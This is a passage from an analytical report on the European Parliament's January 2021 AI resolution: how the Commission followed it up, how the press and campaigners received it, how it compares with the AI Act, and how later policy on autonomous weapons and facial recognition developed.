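The European Parliament's procedure file lists the Commission's written reply to the resolution as SP(2021)223, dated 9 July 2021, which was 170 days after the vote. The reply was late under the two institutions' 2010 framework agreement, which provides that the Commission should report on what it has done about Parliament's requests within three months, or within four if a request needs more work.

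The procedure file records the Commission's reply but not its contents, so it does not show whether the Commission accepted, declined or passed to national governments Parliament's requests on autonomous weapons, facial recognition and social scoring. Parltrack gives the same reference number for the reply to a resolution on the EU's list of tax havens, which Parliament adopted that week by 587 votes to 50. The Commission evidently answered several of the session's resolutions under one number.

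A more recent reply, the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on drones* (2026), summarises the resolution and then responds to only 31 of its more than 300 paragraphs. The Commission can therefore answer a resolution without accepting or refusing a particular demand in it. Such replies are routine. *European Commission follow-up to European Parliament requests 2019-2021*, a volume from Parliament's research service by Bacian, Binder and colleagues (2022), fills more than 2,000 pages with three years of them.

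The Commission's views on the main subjects were already public before July 2021. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief and a vice-president of the Commission, had answered a member's written question on autonomous weapons. He wrote that the EU regarded the UN weapons convention as the relevant forum because it brings together diplomatic, legal and military expertise and includes civil society (Borrell, 2020, *Parliamentary question*). He also pointed to the 11 guiding principles that the UN expert group had agreed in 2019. The Commission could therefore agree with paragraph 28 of the resolution, which names the same forum, without changing its policy. Paragraph 49, which asks for a binding international instrument, went further than Borrell's support for the talks.

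On civil uses, the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, three months after the vote and eleven weeks before its reply. The proposal sought to ban social scoring by public authorities, limit police use of live facial recognition and exclude purely military systems from its scope.

### Campaigners and the press

No dated statement from Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch or a digital-rights group on the January resolution has been found, though they may have responded to it. In *Artificial intelligence: the red line on killer robots crossed?*, the defence news site Bruxelles2 called Parliament's position firm but "still considered too weak for some". The article's summary does not name the critics.

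Campaigners against autonomous weapons would have had reasons to give the 2021 resolution a muted response. Unlike the 2018 resolution, it covered other subjects as well as autonomous weapons. It also set out when LAWS could be lawful, and its rapporteur was from the far right. To welcome paragraph 29, a campaign for a complete ban would have had to ignore paragraph 34.

On 15 January 2021, five days before the final vote, the left-wing group in Parliament, now called The Left, published a study it had commissioned on military AI. The study was therefore not a reaction to the resolution, but it shows that the group was still working on the subject after Demirel's amendment calling for a ban on military AI had failed.

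The trade press covered the part of the resolution on civil uses of AI. Biometric Update's cautious headline, *New European Parliament guidelines for AI and facial recognition invite moratorium consideration*, fits paragraph 56, in which Parliament asked the Commission only to assess the consequences of a moratorium. The article also quotes Lebreton as saying his report was meant to "prepare the Commission's legislative proposal on this subject".

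Opponents of facial recognition celebrated a later vote, in October 2021, when Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in policing and criminal justice by 377 votes to 248. Common Dreams (2021) reported that critics of the technology called it a "big win for human rights". Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist who had steered the text through committee, said that Parliament was calling for a moratorium on police facial recognition "for the first time ever". The news site EUobserver, which Common Dreams quotes, also described the vote as Parliament's first official position in favour of a ban on biometric mass surveillance.

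Neither treated the January resolution as a precedent. This is a sensible reading of paragraph 56, since Parliament had kept the disputed words about a prior study.

The October moratorium would have lasted until four conditions were met, which Digital Watch's *European Parliament calls for ban on automated recognition in public spaces* sets out:

- Technical standards fully comply with fundamental rights.
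- The results are free of bias and discrimination.
- The law provides strict safeguards against misuse, and strict democratic control.
- There is empirical evidence that the technology is necessary and proportionate.

The conditions on technical standards and safeguards closely match paragraph 56. But the Civil Liberties Committee drafted the October text and had given an opinion on Lebreton's report, so the shared wording may have come from that committee. Parliament went further on scoring in October, opposing AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals in general, not only by public authorities. It also called for a ban on private facial recognition databases such as Clearview AI's, which collects photographs of faces from the internet.

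### Listings, citations and effects

A later text can refer to a resolution without relying on it. Parliament's resolutions open with a list of documents to which it has "regard", and inclusion means only that the drafters thought a document relevant. A citation is more significant when the later text uses the resolution to support a point. Showing an effect on policy requires evidence that an institution acted differently because of the resolution.

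The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. A national contact point added the January 2021 resolution on 9 July 2025, four and a half years after the vote. The entry, *Resolution on AI* (2025), formally lists the resolution but does not show that anyone has followed it.

Parliament made its own broad statement on AI in 2022, in a resolution on AI in a digital age. The committee report behind it, European Parliament (2022), has a wide-ranging "having regard to" list. The list includes the AI Act proposal, a proposal on data governance and the regulation on the European Defence Fund, but does not indicate what Parliament took from each. The subject had also shifted towards competition. Parliament warned that the EU was lagging behind China and the United States, and adopted the text by 495 votes to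 34 with 102 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*).

The shift is clearer in military matters. On 22 January 2026, five years after the Lebreton vote, Parliament adopted *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026) by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. The resolution first cites the EU treaties, including the mutual defence clause, and the proposal for the Union's 2028–2034 budget. HowTheyVote.eu's *Drones and new systems of warfare* records that 102 of the 111 Socialists and Democrats who took part voted in favour, as did 35 of the 49 Greens, while 34 of the 39 participating members of The Left voted against.

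In its reply to that resolution, the European Commission wrote about production capacity, rare earths, Ukrainian know-how and defence against hostile drones. It mentioned autonomous flight as a field in which small firms could innovate, but did not mention autonomous weapons or human control. In 2021 Parliament had asked for limits on what autonomous weapons may decide. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed what Parliament and the Commission wanted from each other on drones, and their exchange in 2026 was mostly about how to build more of them.

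Kakko's criticism of the "last resort" clause is a clear example of a scholar using the 2021 text in an argument. Others writing about the EU and autonomous weapons relied on Parliament's 2018 resolution. *The European Defence Fund* (2024), by the British disarmament organisation Article 36, describes Parliament's voice as apparently the most explicit in the EU and uses the 2018 resolution as its leading example. The European Student Think Tank took its definition of LAWS from the same resolution, including its exclusion of automated, remotely operated and teleoperated systems. The older text is easier to cite because it has one subject and defines it consistently. Tigner overestimated how often people would return to the 2021 text when he wrote that year that it set out Parliament's "definitive position" on military AI.

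The most plausible effect on policy is in the rules of the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development. As the campaign group Article 36 explains, the regulation on the fund excludes certain lethal autonomous weapons, and all 27 governments voted for it in the Council. The exclusion is binding, unlike the resolution, but it is narrower than Parliament's demand. It covers only weapons that strike humans without the possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets. A munition designed to find and destroy unmanned radar equipment would probably remain eligible for funding.

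The January resolution could not have caused the exclusion, because in paragraph 41 Parliament welcomed an agreement on it that negotiators had already reached. Parliament had been working on the issue for years. In its 2018 resolution, it had already recalled its position on the European Defence Fund's predecessor, the European Defence Industrial Development Programme. Parliament is also a legislator on defence funding, so it could negotiate the rules instead of only asking for them.

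### The resolution and the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is the law that Lebreton's report was meant to help prepare. The Act and the resolution compare as follows on five subjects:

| Subject | Parliament's request in January 2021 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | A common European framework that includes military uses | Does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
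| Social scoring | An explicit ban on mass scoring by public authorities to restrict citizens' rights | Bans certain harmful scoring by public and private bodies |
| Facial recognition | A study of a moratorium | No moratorium; a ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
| Deepfakes | Labels | A duty to disclose that content is artificial |
| Courts | Humans make all final decisions | Strict rules for AI that helps judges, and a recital that reserves the final decision to humans |

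On military AI, the EU did the opposite of what Parliament had asked. Finabel (2026), a centre for cooperation between European armies, traces the exclusion of military AI in Article 2(3) to two legal grounds. First, the EU treaties leave national security and the defence of a state's territory to the member states. Second, they have separate rules for foreign and security policy, for which the EU's legislators considered public international law the better framework. Santopinto writes in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons* that the EU formally has no competence in military AI.

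The exclusion depends on what a system is for, not how it works. The AI Act does not apply when an army uses software to recognise faces from a drone, but it does apply if a police force later takes over the same software to search a crowd. A weapon that only armed forces use falls outside the Act however much control a human has over it, so the Act has no bearing on the dispute over paragraph 34.

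The Act's ban on social scoring goes further than the resolution by covering companies as well as public authorities. But it is also more limited, since it bans a score based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion, or that occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A city that refused housing to residents because they had unpaid library fines would probably break the rule, while a bank that used relevant financial records to assess a loan would normally not.

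The biometric rules are harder to compare, because Parliament had asked for a study and the legislators went straight to permanent rules. Under the Act, police may use live remote identification in public places only to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They generally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Searching recorded footage afterwards is allowed but counts as high-risk and has its own conditions. The Act also forbids the mass collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. That practice is much closer to what Parliament had condemned in October 2021 than to anything in paragraph 56.

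The resemblances on scoring, deepfakes and courts are weak evidence of influence, since others had made the same demands earlier. The Commission's expert group on AI recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring in June 2019, before Lebreton was named rapporteur. The Commission also left out the January resolution when it reviewed Parliament's work in the explanatory memorandum to its April 2021 proposal. It listed the October 2020 resolutions on ethics, liability and copyright, followed by Parliament's work on AI in criminal matters and in education, culture and the audiovisual sector, although Parliament had not yet adopted the texts on criminal matters and education.

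Commission staff may have read Lebreton's report, but the omission suggests that the Commission saw the October 2020 resolutions as the ones that mattered for its proposal. That would be unsurprising, because the ethics resolution formally requested legislation and had passed with a far larger majority. Parliament's strongest influence on the final Act came later, when it negotiated the text with the Council. In June 2023 it voted for a complete ban on live biometric identification in public places, and in December it accepted exceptions for the police as part of a compromise.

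### Autonomous weapons since 2021

Five years after the resolution, members of the French National Assembly were still asking for much the same on autonomous weapons as the European Parliament had. An Assemblée nationale report on a proposed resolution supports opening international negotiations, with binding prohibitions and rules. It also invites France and the EU to take a clear position in favour of meaningful human control over lethal force, which suggests that the sponsors did not think the EU's existing position was clear enough.

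One obstacle is that the UN expert group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Its current mandate, which runs to 2026, is to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. The French report argues that a new political push is needed because the mandate is ending.

States that wanted faster progress also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York on autonomous weapons. The consultations took place in May 2025. An Assembly vote can widen the discussion but cannot bind states to a treaty they have not joined. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the target for a legally binding instrument, and the European Student Think Tank uses his call as the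 starting point for judging the EU's position.

The proposals have meanwhile moved towards combining bans with limits. Damien Cottier, a Swiss liberal, proposed one version to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe as a middle way between an outright ban and no regulation. States would recognise that fully autonomous weapons without any meaningful human control can never comply with humanitarian and human rights law, and would develop a legal framework alongside that ban. This resembles the permissive reading of paragraph 34, but the two-tier approach was already common in the UN debate, so Cottier need not have taken it from the European Parliament.

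Parliament's resolution asked for negotiations to prohibit these weapons, whereas Cottier's committee held that existing international law already prohibits them. If the committee is right, a state could not defend using such a weapon by pointing out that no treaty names it. A new treaty would still help settle which weapons lack meaningful human control, which Parliament's text leaves unclear.
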